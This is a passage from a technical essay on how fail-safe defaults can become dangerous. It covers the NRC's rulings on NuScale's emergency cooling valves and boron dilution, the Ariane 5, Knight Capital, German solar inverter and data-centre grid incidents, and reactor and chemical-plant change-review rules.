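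NuScale also compared the block valve with the pilot assemblies of relief valves in boiling-water reactors. Those assemblies have a long service record, but they work in steam, have more time to act and start from a closed position. Another precedent involved the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. In 2016 an NRC appeal panel, which had considerable test and operating data, accepted that a safety valve's failure to reclose could count as passive.

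The staff had the better case under existing policy, which counts a part that has to move as active unless evidence shows that its failure isn't credible. There was little such evidence for this valve, and building it to the usual nuclear codes could not make up for that. As the staff noted, if good manufacture were enough, emergency cooling systems would not need second pumps either.

The two sides also used different measures of harm. NuScale told the commissioners that a stuck block valve would not cause core damage, which it defined as fuel cladding hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The staff applied a stricter limit because NuScale had classed the mistaken opening of a main valve as an event to expect during the plant's life, and the rules require enough margin to prevent any fuel damage in such events. Both could have been right about what would happen, because fuel can exceed the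 stricter limit well before its cladding reaches 2,200°F.

### A better valve or a better supply?

The staff gave the commissioners three options. One was to confirm that the single-failure criterion applied. NuScale would then have to redo its analyses, change the design or seek an exemption. Another was to grant NuScale's request for this valve alone. Many of the staff involved thought granting it would weaken the plant's defence in depth.

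The remaining option was to consider how often the block valve would be needed. If NuScale could show that the DC supply was highly reliable, the trip valves would seldom open by mistake, and an imperfect block valve would matter less.

For example, suppose the supply fails once in 100 years and each block valve fails to close once in 1,000 demands. If the valves fail independently, at least one of the five main valves will open too early about once in 20,000 years. With a supply ten times as reliable, this would happen about once in 200,000 years.

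A better supply would also reduce the risk from a flaw shared by all five block valves. When DC power is lost, all five must work at once, so a shared flaw could let every main valve open at full pressure. With a beta factor of 5%, this would happen about once in 2 million years with the first supply and once in 20 million years with the second. A single-failure analysis of one stuck valve would not cover either case. These rates are illustrative, but they show why the quality of a supply can matter even when losing it triggers the safety action.

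NuScale did not favour this route because it might disrupt the licensing of the DC system. The staff noted that the company already had good reason to make the supply reliable, since losing it would shut down the module and eventually empty reactor coolant into the containment. They recommended either applying the criterion or taking account of the supply, and advised against making an exception.

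### The commissioners' ruling

On 2 July 2019 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to review NuScale's accident analyses without assuming that a block valve failed to close. *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the staff's final evaluation of the US600, reports that they did so because they found this approach consistent with the agency's safety goals for core damage and large releases of radioactivity, and with its policies on using risk estimates in decisions, including a 1995 statement.

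The commissioners did not accept NuScale's argument that the valve was passive. Their order referred to "a single active failure", and the staff continued to call the valve an active component. But the commissioners agreed that the design analysis did not have to include the valve failing to close. The staff concluded from this and earlier decisions that the NRC had some discretion, in particular cases, over when to apply the single-failure criterion.

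The ruling is easier to defend as a judgement about the whole plant than about the valve. Based on NuScale's risk assessment, the staff expected the US600 to meet the safety goals even with the weaker defence in depth. According to NRC, the benchmarks for those goals are core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a module's operation and a large release less than once in a million. If the estimates are far below these limits, the valve could be much less reliable than NuScale assumed and the plant would still meet them. But the benchmarks don't measure the lesser fuel damage that concerned the staff, and no service record supported an estimate of this valve's reliability.

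The valves remained a concern after the ruling. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that in 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked to review the testing of the emergency cooling valves, along with an updated risk assessment. According to Utility Dive, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the design the NRC had approved differed from the one NuScale planned to sell.

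### Narrow openings in the US460

The NRC approved the US460 in May 2025. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) explains that the higher power raised the normal operating pressure to 2,000 pounds per square inch, about 136 times atmospheric pressure. NuScale therefore strengthened the reactor and containment vessels. The emergency cooling system now had four main valves, two for venting and two for recirculation, and at least one of each had to open for it to work.

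When the US460 loses DC power, all eight trip valves open and the two vent valves open immediately, according to the NRC. In the US600, block valves held the vent valves shut until the pressure fell, but nothing does this in the US460. The NRC staff's inventory of the system lists main valves, trip valves, reset valves and flow restrictors, but no separate block valves. The recirculation valves open later, so they may have kept some pressure-dependent delay.

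NuScale instead limits how fast the coolant can escape. It put a venturi, a pipe section with a narrow throat, between the reactor vessel and each main valve. The throat is 3.5 inches wide for a vent valve and one inch for a recirculation valve. The venturis slow the loss of pressure if a valve opens by mistake. Without them, steam might insulate the fuel's surface from the water, causing the fuel to overheat. They also reduce the pressure and heat that reach the containment.

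A venturi has no moving parts, so NuScale no longer needs to prove that a new kind of valve will shut the vent path in time. Instead, the vent valves open at full pressure whenever the DC supply fails, and the analysis has to show that the plant can withstand the blowdown. This design deals with the risk of a stuck valve more robustly, but a blowdown is now the expected result of a power failure alone, whereas before it also required a stuck valve.

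### Power to keep the valves closed

Stored energy opens the US460's valves, so the advisory committee lists the lack of any need for electrical power among the design's main safety features. But the valves are also part of the barrier that keeps coolant in the reactor. According to the NRC staff, they can hold coolant in during normal operation only while the US460's power supply, called the augmented DC power system, is working.

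The staff accepted NuScale's classification of the main, trip and reset valves as safety-related. They described the valves as required to stay closed when there is no trip signal and no loss of augmented DC power. The requirement to open has no such condition, since the valves open without power.

The supply's name suggests that it belongs to an intermediate category. In the 2019 dispute, the NRC staff used "augmented" for the extra quality measures and testing that an owner may apply to equipment outside the safety-related class. Analysts can count on the venturis in accident analyses, but if the new supply is also outside that class, they can't count on it to hold the vent valves shut, however reliable it is.

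If the supply were fully safety-related, analysts could assume that the valves stay closed, but NuScale would have to build and maintain the supply to the stricter standard. The company would also lose part of the benefit of a plant that can cool itself without electricity. Under either classification, the owner has to keep the supply working to avoid needless blowdowns. Designers can neglect a supply when they believe that losing it is harmless, as happened with the air supply for the scram valves in boiling-water reactors.

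### How passive cooling can restart the reactor

The other problem concerned the plant's state after the valves have opened or another cooling system has taken over. The reactor's water contains dissolved boron, which helps keep the chain reaction stopped. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed steam is nearly pure water.

In normal operation, hot water rises through the riser, a wide tube above the core, then flows over the top and sinks through the downcomer, the space around the riser. The US600 could also remove heat after a shutdown through its steam generators, two coils of tubes outside the riser. If the reactor lost water, or its water shrank as it cooled, the level could drop below the top of the riser and interrupt the circulation. Steam would still condense on the tubes and drip into the downcomer, and dilute water would collect just below the core's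 inlet. If this water later flowed into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

NuScale had already asked for an exemption from part of General Design Criterion 27, which covers control of the nuclear reaction in an accident. In place of that part, the company adopted a rule that no analysed accident could damage the fuel, so it did not study the consequences of a return to power with damaged fuel. This made the assumption about the block valves more important, because the staff's calculations suggested that one stuck valve might damage some fuel.

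In May 2020, late in the review, NuScale added holes to the US600's riser and changed the conditions that triggered emergency cooling. Borated water could now flow through the holes into the downcomer even when the water level was below the top of the riser. NuScale Power (2020) analysed leaks of about 6 to 40 gallons (23 to 151 litres) a minute for the NRC and found that, in most cases, low reactor pressure would open the emergency valves before much dilute water had collected.

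The difficult case was a leak with a very cold pool. After about 20 hours, pressure would fall enough for the main valves to open by themselves. Even if the analysis ignored this, flow through the holes would keep enough boron in the downcomer for 24 hours. The emergency system would then open automatically if the plant had lost AC power. If AC power was available, no trip signal was likely within 72 hours, so the plant would stay in the worrying state longer with power than without it.

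NuScale acknowledged that an opening between 24 and 72 hours might come after the level had dropped below the holes and a boron difference had developed. It argued that the core would still be safe because water would initially flow out of the core as the pressure fell. It also estimated that leaks of this kind, combined with operators failing to follow the plant's operating limits, would occur about 6 times in 10 million years.

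NuScale estimated that a shared failure would keep all five main valves from opening on low pressure 5 times in a trillion years. If that figure includes the frequency of the leak itself, all five valves would fail together about once in 120,000 demands. NuScale said that even this would not damage the core. Still, the estimate is very low for valves without operating experience, and it depends on a judgement about shared causes that few records could test.

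NuScale Power thought it should not have needed these calculations. It told the NRC that applying the commissioners' 2019 ruling would have settled the matter through risk estimates, and that this opportunity had been "lost". The ruling concerned one valve, but NuScale was using it to argue against detailed analysis of a different problem. The advisory committee was not yet satisfied, and in 2020 it asked to see a successful recovery strategy for boron dilution.

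### Baskets of boron and a timer

The US460 has riser holes at several heights and baskets of boron oxide pellets in the containment. When the main valves open, steam condenses on the containment wall, and a channel directs some of the condensed water into the baskets. Another channel supplies extra flow to the inside of each basket. The pellets dissolve, mixing tubes carry the solution to the bottom of the containment, and the recirculation valves return the borated water to the reactor.

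This works only after the emergency valves have opened. If the steam generators are cooling the reactor and the valves remain closed, no steam reaches the baskets. This safe state is acceptable only for a limited time, so NuScale added a timer that opens the valves eight hours after any reactor trip, which moves the plant to another safe state.

The timer also limits the buildup of flammable gas. Radiation splits some of the reactor's water into hydrogen and oxygen. The plant normally keeps enough hydrogen dissolved in the water to prevent oxygen from forming, but the system that does this may be closed off after a trip. Gas would then collect at the top of the reactor vessel, where it could burn and disable the emergency cooling system. NuScale calculated that enough gas to do this would take much longer than eight hours to collect. Once the valves open, the gas passes into the containment,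 where a recombiner turns the hydrogen and oxygen back into water.

Operators may block the timer if they confirm that the reactor will stay shut down when cold and that enough hydrogen will remain in the water. Blocking it prevents an unnecessary blowdown after an ordinary trip, but it also lets people stop a safety action. The future plant owner will have to write the detailed procedures, and the NRC notes that the owner will need to account for the build-up of gas. An operator who considers only the boron and forgets the gas could block the timer wrongly.

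The baskets also need maintenance. Workers load pellets into hoppers during refuelling, then release them remotely into the baskets after draining the containment. The amount and size of the pellets can change with each new load of fuel. If a reactor safety valve opens, steam might enter the containment and partly dissolve the pellets, even if the emergency cooling system never operated. The operating rules therefore require checking the boron before the reactor restarts.

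NuScale's calculations show that the reactor stays shut down for at least 72 hours, even with one control rod stuck out of the core. The company argued that it did not need such cautious assumptions for the period from 72 hours to seven days. The staff disagreed, but accepted the seven-day result because the boron concentration stayed above the necessary level even with the stuck rod included.

The calculated margin was small. The staff concluded from a detailed simulation of the water's movement that the boron would mix well enough, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted this conclusion. NuScale no longer needed the exemption from Criterion 27. The committee still advised the company to calculate how much safety its cautious assumptions added, and wanted the owner to demonstrate an adequate margin for every new load of fuel. A refuelling that changes the core could make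 the same valves and baskets inadequate.

### Which risks rose and which fell?

The advisory committee found that the redesign slightly increased the core damage frequency but greatly reduced the large-release frequency, to a negligible level. Both frequencies met the NRC's goals by a wide margin. Tests had also resolved the committee's remaining concerns about whether the emergency cooling valves would open on demand.

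These results are for the redesigned plant as a whole, so they don't show that opening the vent valves immediately is safer than blocking them. The committee attributed the changes in risk mainly to the revised emergency cooling system and to new venturis on the pipes that add and remove reactor water. If one of those pipes breaks outside the containment, the reactor now loses less coolant, and the plant can cope without operator action or extra water. Such breaks were among the main contributors to large releases in the US600.

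The committee did not say what caused the small rise in core damage frequency. Removing the third vent valve might have contributed, but if one open vent valve is enough, the third would have added little protection under the beta-factor model. Removing it also left one fewer valve that could open when it should stay closed.

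## How have safe defaults become dangerous in other industries?

NuScale re-examined its power-loss default while licensing a new reactor. The developers of the Ariane 5 rocket and the American brokerage Knight Capital each changed a system without fully checking how it would fail, and each discovered the flaw through a costly accident. German grid operators found a similar flaw in hundreds of thousands of solar installations before it caused a blackout.

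### Ariane 5: two healthy computers shut down

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded less than 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both of the rocket's guidance units had shut themselves down, although neither had a hardware fault.

Each unit used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's computer turned these measurements into angles and speeds and sent them to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. A second unit with identical hardware and software ran alongside the active one, and the main computer would switch to it if the active unit failed.

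The unit's design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. If the software hit an exception, an error that interrupts a program's normal sequence, the specification required the unit to report a failure, save the details and stop its processor. Once stopped, the unit was useless for the rest of the flight because it could not easily work out the rocket's orientation again.

The board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for such failures because a broken unit might send false angles, and the backup is very unlikely to break at the same moment.

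The exception came from a calculation that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, a guidance unit has to establish which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, it continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's different launch sequence made the feature pointless, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

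The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal speed that the unit sensed. It then converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert.

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail in this way and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80% and because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about horizontal bias on Ariane 4's flight path. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone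 had used flight-path data to check the unprotected variables.

| Seconds after the ignition sequence began | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode, with alignment still running |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| About 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

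When the active unit failed, the main computer had no backup left. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. In the board's view, the mission was lost as soon as both units had stopped. Redundancy gave no protection because the two units ran the same code on almost the same input.

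The board judged that the conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket and that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". It recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. It also advised confining an exception to the task that caused it where possible. Doing so on Ariane 5 would have stopped the alignment calculation and left the rest of the unit running.

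Continuing to send data would be the wrong response to some faults. If a gyroscope breaks, the main computer should ignore that unit and use the other one. A design could handle both cases by having a faulty unit mark its data as doubtful but keep sending it. The main computer would then use data from a healthy unit if there was one, and doubtful data only if there wasn't.

A realistic test would have revealed the problem. The supplier had tested the unit thoroughly for conditions such as vibration, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The developers had planned to include the real units in the full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to rely on earlier tests or on Ariane 4's record.

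The shutdown rule depended on the assumption that horizontal bias would stay small while alignment was running. As long as no normal flight could trigger a software error, engineers could reasonably treat an exception as a sign of broken hardware. When the assumption stopped being true, a normal flight could cause an exception, and the rule switched off both units.

### Knight Capital: the old version was no longer safe

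Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router sent millions of unintended orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC (2013)*, a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

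The trouble began with Power Peg, a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier stage of the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone reactivated it, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

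Power Peg resembled an energize-to-trip circuit because it kept running until it received a signal to stop. Knight could have made it safer by requiring it to receive a fresh count of the shares still to be traded before sending each new order. Moving the counter would then have stopped Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A technician installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

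The first signs appeared before trading began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg now ran on those servers too. If the router divided orders evenly, this would have raised Power Peg's share of the orders from an eighth to all of them.

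Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were affected too, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

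Going back safely would have meant turning off the reused flag as well as removing the new code, because the old version had worked only before orders carried that flag. Removing the code was a natural thing to try, since people tend to suspect an update when a fault appears just after it, and the previous version had a record of working.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have been safer. Customers' orders would have gone unfilled, and Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought, but its positions would have stopped growing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such incidents and needed clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system.

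Nothing disconnected the router automatically either. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. Knight's final positions totaled more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, based on their profits and losses, but not for the router.

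The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more widely. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on controlling the risks of market access.

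Knight's technicians apparently assumed that the previous version of the software was a safe fallback. It was no longer safe once Knight gave the old flag a new meaning and live orders began to carry that flag.

### The 50.2 Hz problem: too many inverters with one setting

Germany's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second, synchronized with most of continental Europe. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Solar panels produce direct current, so they feed the grid through inverters.

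Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys says that requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 obliged small generators on Germany's low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Such limits were set because solar panels may keep a neighbourhood's wires live, and endanger people, after a fault cuts it off from the main grid. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, explains that inverters often used an abnormal frequency as a sign that they had lost connection to the main grid.

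For a single house, switching off was a good default. It helped protect people from live wires, and it slightly reduced generation when the whole grid had too much power. Solar power then supplied so little of Germany's electricity that nobody needed to consider what would happen if every inverter switched off together.

By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, 70% of it on the low-voltage network. The European grid was designed to withstand a sudden loss of up to 3 GW. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites an Ecofys study which estimated that, under unfavourable conditions, about 9 GW of German solar power would switch off if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Döring later put the worst case at about 14 GW.

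Suppose a fault suddenly disconnects 2 GW of demand on a sunny day, and the surplus pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of solar power then switches off, the grid goes from a surplus of 2 GW to a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice what its reserves can cover. The frequency falls quickly. At 49.5 Hz, other small generators, including wind farms and biomass plants, would have switched off too. The BMWi put their capacity at 27 GW. Their default worked in the wrong direction from the start, because it removed generation when the grid was already short of it.

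At 49 Hz, the grid begins to cut off customers automatically to prevent a collapse. ENTSO-E's simulations showed that the first round of cuts might not be enough until the German and Italian operators had finished changing their inverters.

The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006. ENTSO-E found that losing 2 GW of demand could well push the frequency to a critical threshold if it was already 0.05 to 0.1 Hz away from normal.

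### Changing 315,000 switches

Engineers could prevent a simultaneous shutdown by programming each inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose, or by setting different inverters to shut off at different frequencies. If 9 GW of solar power were spread evenly over 12 cut-off frequencies, for example, reaching each one would remove only 0.75 GW.

The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary by FNN, a German technical forum for electricity networks, recommended gradual reduction where possible, but FNN expected about two-thirds of the older systems to use staggered cut-offs instead. About 315,000 systems needed the change, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million. Installers would have to visit most of them, since usually only systems well above 100 kilowatts could be adjusted remotely. The plan exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less, including those on most family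 homes.

New solar systems could use safer settings from April 2011 and had to from January 2012. An ordinance that took effect in July 2012 extended the requirement to existing systems. Owners had to cooperate or risk losing their guaranteed solar payments, but electricity customers bore the cost.

By Döring's count, about 400,000 systems needed changing, and installers could manage at most 11,000 a month. At that rate the work would take three years, but the ordinance allowed less than two and a half. pv magazine (2014) reported in August 2014 that about 200,000 systems had been changed. Operators had also missed a May deadline for medium-sized systems, partly because the work involved so many network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers.

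ENTSO-E calculated that even after the full German and Italian programmes, about 8.2 GW of capacity across Europe would still switch off at 50.2 Hz, more than the safe limit of about 6 GW. It called for changes in other countries and for new generators to stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz.

Staying connected over a wider frequency range, called ride-through, weakens the protection that the old setting provided. An inverter that tolerates larger changes in frequency may take longer to detect that its local network has been cut off from the main grid. ENTSO-E noted that engineers were looking for better detection methods. Network companies also had to adjust the standby generators they use to supply customers during maintenance.

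Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire, which also reports cases where it has helped steady the grid.

The original rule was based on the assumption that an inverter responded to the grid's frequency without affecting it. That was true when there were a few thousand small inverters, but once hundreds of thousands had the same setting, their combined response could change the frequency enough to cause a blackout.

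### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large data centres now create the opposite problem, because they use power instead of supplying it. Their computers and cooling systems are sensitive to dips in voltage, so when the voltage falls, batteries or a flywheel take over at once, and a diesel generator starts if the interruption lasts. This is a good default for the owner because it keeps the computers running, but the grid suddenly loses demand, which raises both frequency and voltage.

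The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's main grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how, on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it several times, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second.

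During a series of voltage dips, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data centres switched to backup power, though the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them. About 1,260 MW of this switched at the third dip, because some data centres used a counter that typically moved them to backup power after three disturbances within a minute. Those data centres then stayed off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand, which took hours. Counting dips makes sense if repeated dips mean the supply is failing, but here they came from the utility's attempts to restore a line.

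Two more losses followed in February 2025. NERC put them at 1,800 MW and 428 MW, according to Utility Dive. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, puts the larger one at about 1,500 MW. NERC counted two losses above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

The largest event so far in PJM's area came on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a power line out of service in northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of so much demand raised the voltage, which made a second group of data centres disconnect. PJM lost a total of about 3,800 MW, or almost 4% of the demand on its system. Germany's wind farms might have reacted to a mass shutdown of solar panels much as the second group of data centres reacted to the disturbance caused by the first.

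None of these events caused a blackout. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and in 2026 PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when the standards allow 30. The reason for concern is that the largest loss more than doubled in two years.

Engineers disagree about what is wrong with the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine, Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia blames the 2024 event on poor coordination, because nobody had designed the data centres' counters to work with the utility's reconnection attempts. That explanation fits 2024 well, but PJM's preliminary account of 2026 mentions only one fault before the first wave. One fault would not have triggered a counter set to three,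 so sensitivity probably mattered more that day.

Savalia also argues that no individual setting was wrong. Designers chose cautious settings when data centres were too small to noticeably affect the grid, and companies then copied the same designs from site to site. Again, the failed assumption was that one customer's disconnection would not matter to everyone else.

Regulators are moving towards mandatory rules. Texas put ride-through requirements into effect on 1 August 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards, which cover computing sites of 50 MW or more, passed an industry ballot in October.

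Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the commission in November. PJM's filings include ride-through provisions meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in July, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. In August, PJM did not expect NERC's own minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

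### Conditions, code and numbers

These defaults became dangerous for different reasons, which affects where an engineer could have found the problem.

| Default | Main change | Could a test of one unit have revealed the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's guidance unit shuts down after any exception | Operating conditions: a faster build-up of horizontal speed | Yes, with the new flight path as input |
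| Knight's technicians go back to the previous software | Leftover code: a reused flag could activate it | Yes, by sending the old version an order with the flag set |
| An inverter switches off at 50.2 Hz | Number of units sharing the default | No |
| A data centre moves to backup power when the voltage dips | Number and size of units sharing the default | No |

The categories overlap. Ariane 5's alignment function was also leftover code, and it would have done no harm if the developers had removed it. Knight's old code became dangerous partly because the orders reaching it had changed.

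Growth in numbers is the hardest change to notice, because no single step looks important. The 315,000 German systems had a combined capacity of about 9 GW, so the average one supplied at most 29 kilowatts, about a hundred-thousandth of the grid's 3 GW reserve. Once there were around 100,000 systems, the default could overwhelm that reserve on a sunny day. A test of the 100,000th system would have shown its inverter working as required. Its installer had no way of knowing about the danger, which was visible only to someone who added up the capacity of all the systems that shared each setting.

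A bad default also takes longer to correct as more systems use it. Ariane's developers could change the software before the next launch, whereas the German programme had to reach hundreds of thousands of owners while other countries were still connecting new systems.

In May 2026, NERC asked grid planners to widen the list of changes at computing sites that require a new study. Under NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the list should include growth in a site's demand, changes to its electrical settings, and conversion to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Grid companies had to report how they were responding, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the request.

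## How do engineers check a default again after a change?

Reactor owners, chemical companies and builders of programmable safety systems already have written procedures for the kind of review NERC wants at computing sites. Each procedure has to define which changes need a review and what the reviewer must examine.

### Eight questions for a reactor owner

The owner of an American reactor may change the plant without asking the NRC, within limits. The owner compares the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and shows how it copes with the accidents analysed. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the reactor rules, requires a licence amendment before any change that would:

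1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction "with a different result";
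7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the report's methods of analysis.

The sixth question is the most likely to reveal a reversed default. Suppose the report analyses a cooling valve that opens on loss of power, and the owner wants to replace it with one that closes. The new valve may pass the second question because it fails less often than the old one. But a loss of power would now stop the cooling, which is a different result from the one in the report.

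In the 1990s, the test in the rule was whether a change could cause a malfunction "of a different type" (Federal Register, 1998). Read literally, that covered almost any digital device, because a program can freeze in a way that a relay cannot. The wording adopted in 1999 focuses on the malfunction's effect on the plant. If the plant's safety report already covers a valve closing by mistake, it doesn't matter whether a frozen program or a broken relay closed it.

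Passing all eight questions does not show that a change is safe. A replacement that repeats an old, unnoticed flaw will pass because it introduces nothing different. NRC (1997) described section 50.59 as a threshold for deciding when the agency must approve a change, "rather than a safety or acceptability test". The owner's engineers are supposed to decide whether the change is acceptable before they reach the questions. The owner then keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the agency may learn of a wrong answer long after the work is finished.

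### Applying the questions to software

Software makes the sixth question harder to answer. For example, a plant's analysis may assume that its two cooling pumps fail one at a time. If the owner then gives both pumps the same digital controller, one software fault could stop both.

The NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) lets the owner leave a shared failure out of the evaluation if its likelihood is "sufficiently low". The failure must be much less likely than those covered in the safety report, such as single failures, and about as likely as shared failures the report omits, such as design flaws and maintenance errors. The owner bases this argument on the equipment's design, the quality of its development and its operating record. If the argument fails, the owner has to work out how the shared failure would affect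 the plant.

The NRC issued this guidance after its inspectors found inconsistent evaluations. It expected the method to suit new relays, chart recorders, and controls for chillers or diesel generator voltage. The guidance is not aimed at the logic that trips the reactor or starts emergency cooling, where the NRC's policy on digital diversity applies.

Owners have to look closely at anything that joins previously separate equipment, such as a network, a power supply or a shared display. A change that reduces redundancy, diversity, separation or independence needs approval. Replacing two pump controllers with better ones could therefore still need approval if the new ones share a power supply.

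In the guidance's example of a failure analysis, the engineers list the functions that the upgrade adds, removes or combines, any actions it moves between people and machines, and how the equipment will switch between operating modes. They then compare how the old and new equipment fail, including unwanted starts. An operating record counts only if the earlier equipment had a similar design and worked in similar conditions, and Ariane 4's record would not have met the second condition.

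The method's weak point is the meaning of "sufficiently low". Maintenance errors and design flaws caused the failures at Salem and Browns Ferry, so a software fault that is only as likely as such errors and flaws is not negligible. The industry still kept the method in its later guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*.

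In July 2026, the NRC proposed rewriting its licensing rules to let owners answer the first two questions with a risk model. A small enough rise in the calculated frequencies of core damage and large early releases could count as minimal, provided the plant kept its safety margins and defence in depth. The sixth question would stay, so a reversed default would still need approval no matter how small the calculated risk. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

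### Management of change in chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety rule that requires employers whose plants handle highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before each change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the new operating instructions it needs, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Workers must have training in the change before the plant restarts.

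If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a review before start-up. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its specification, that the emergency procedures are adequate and that the change went through the required steps.

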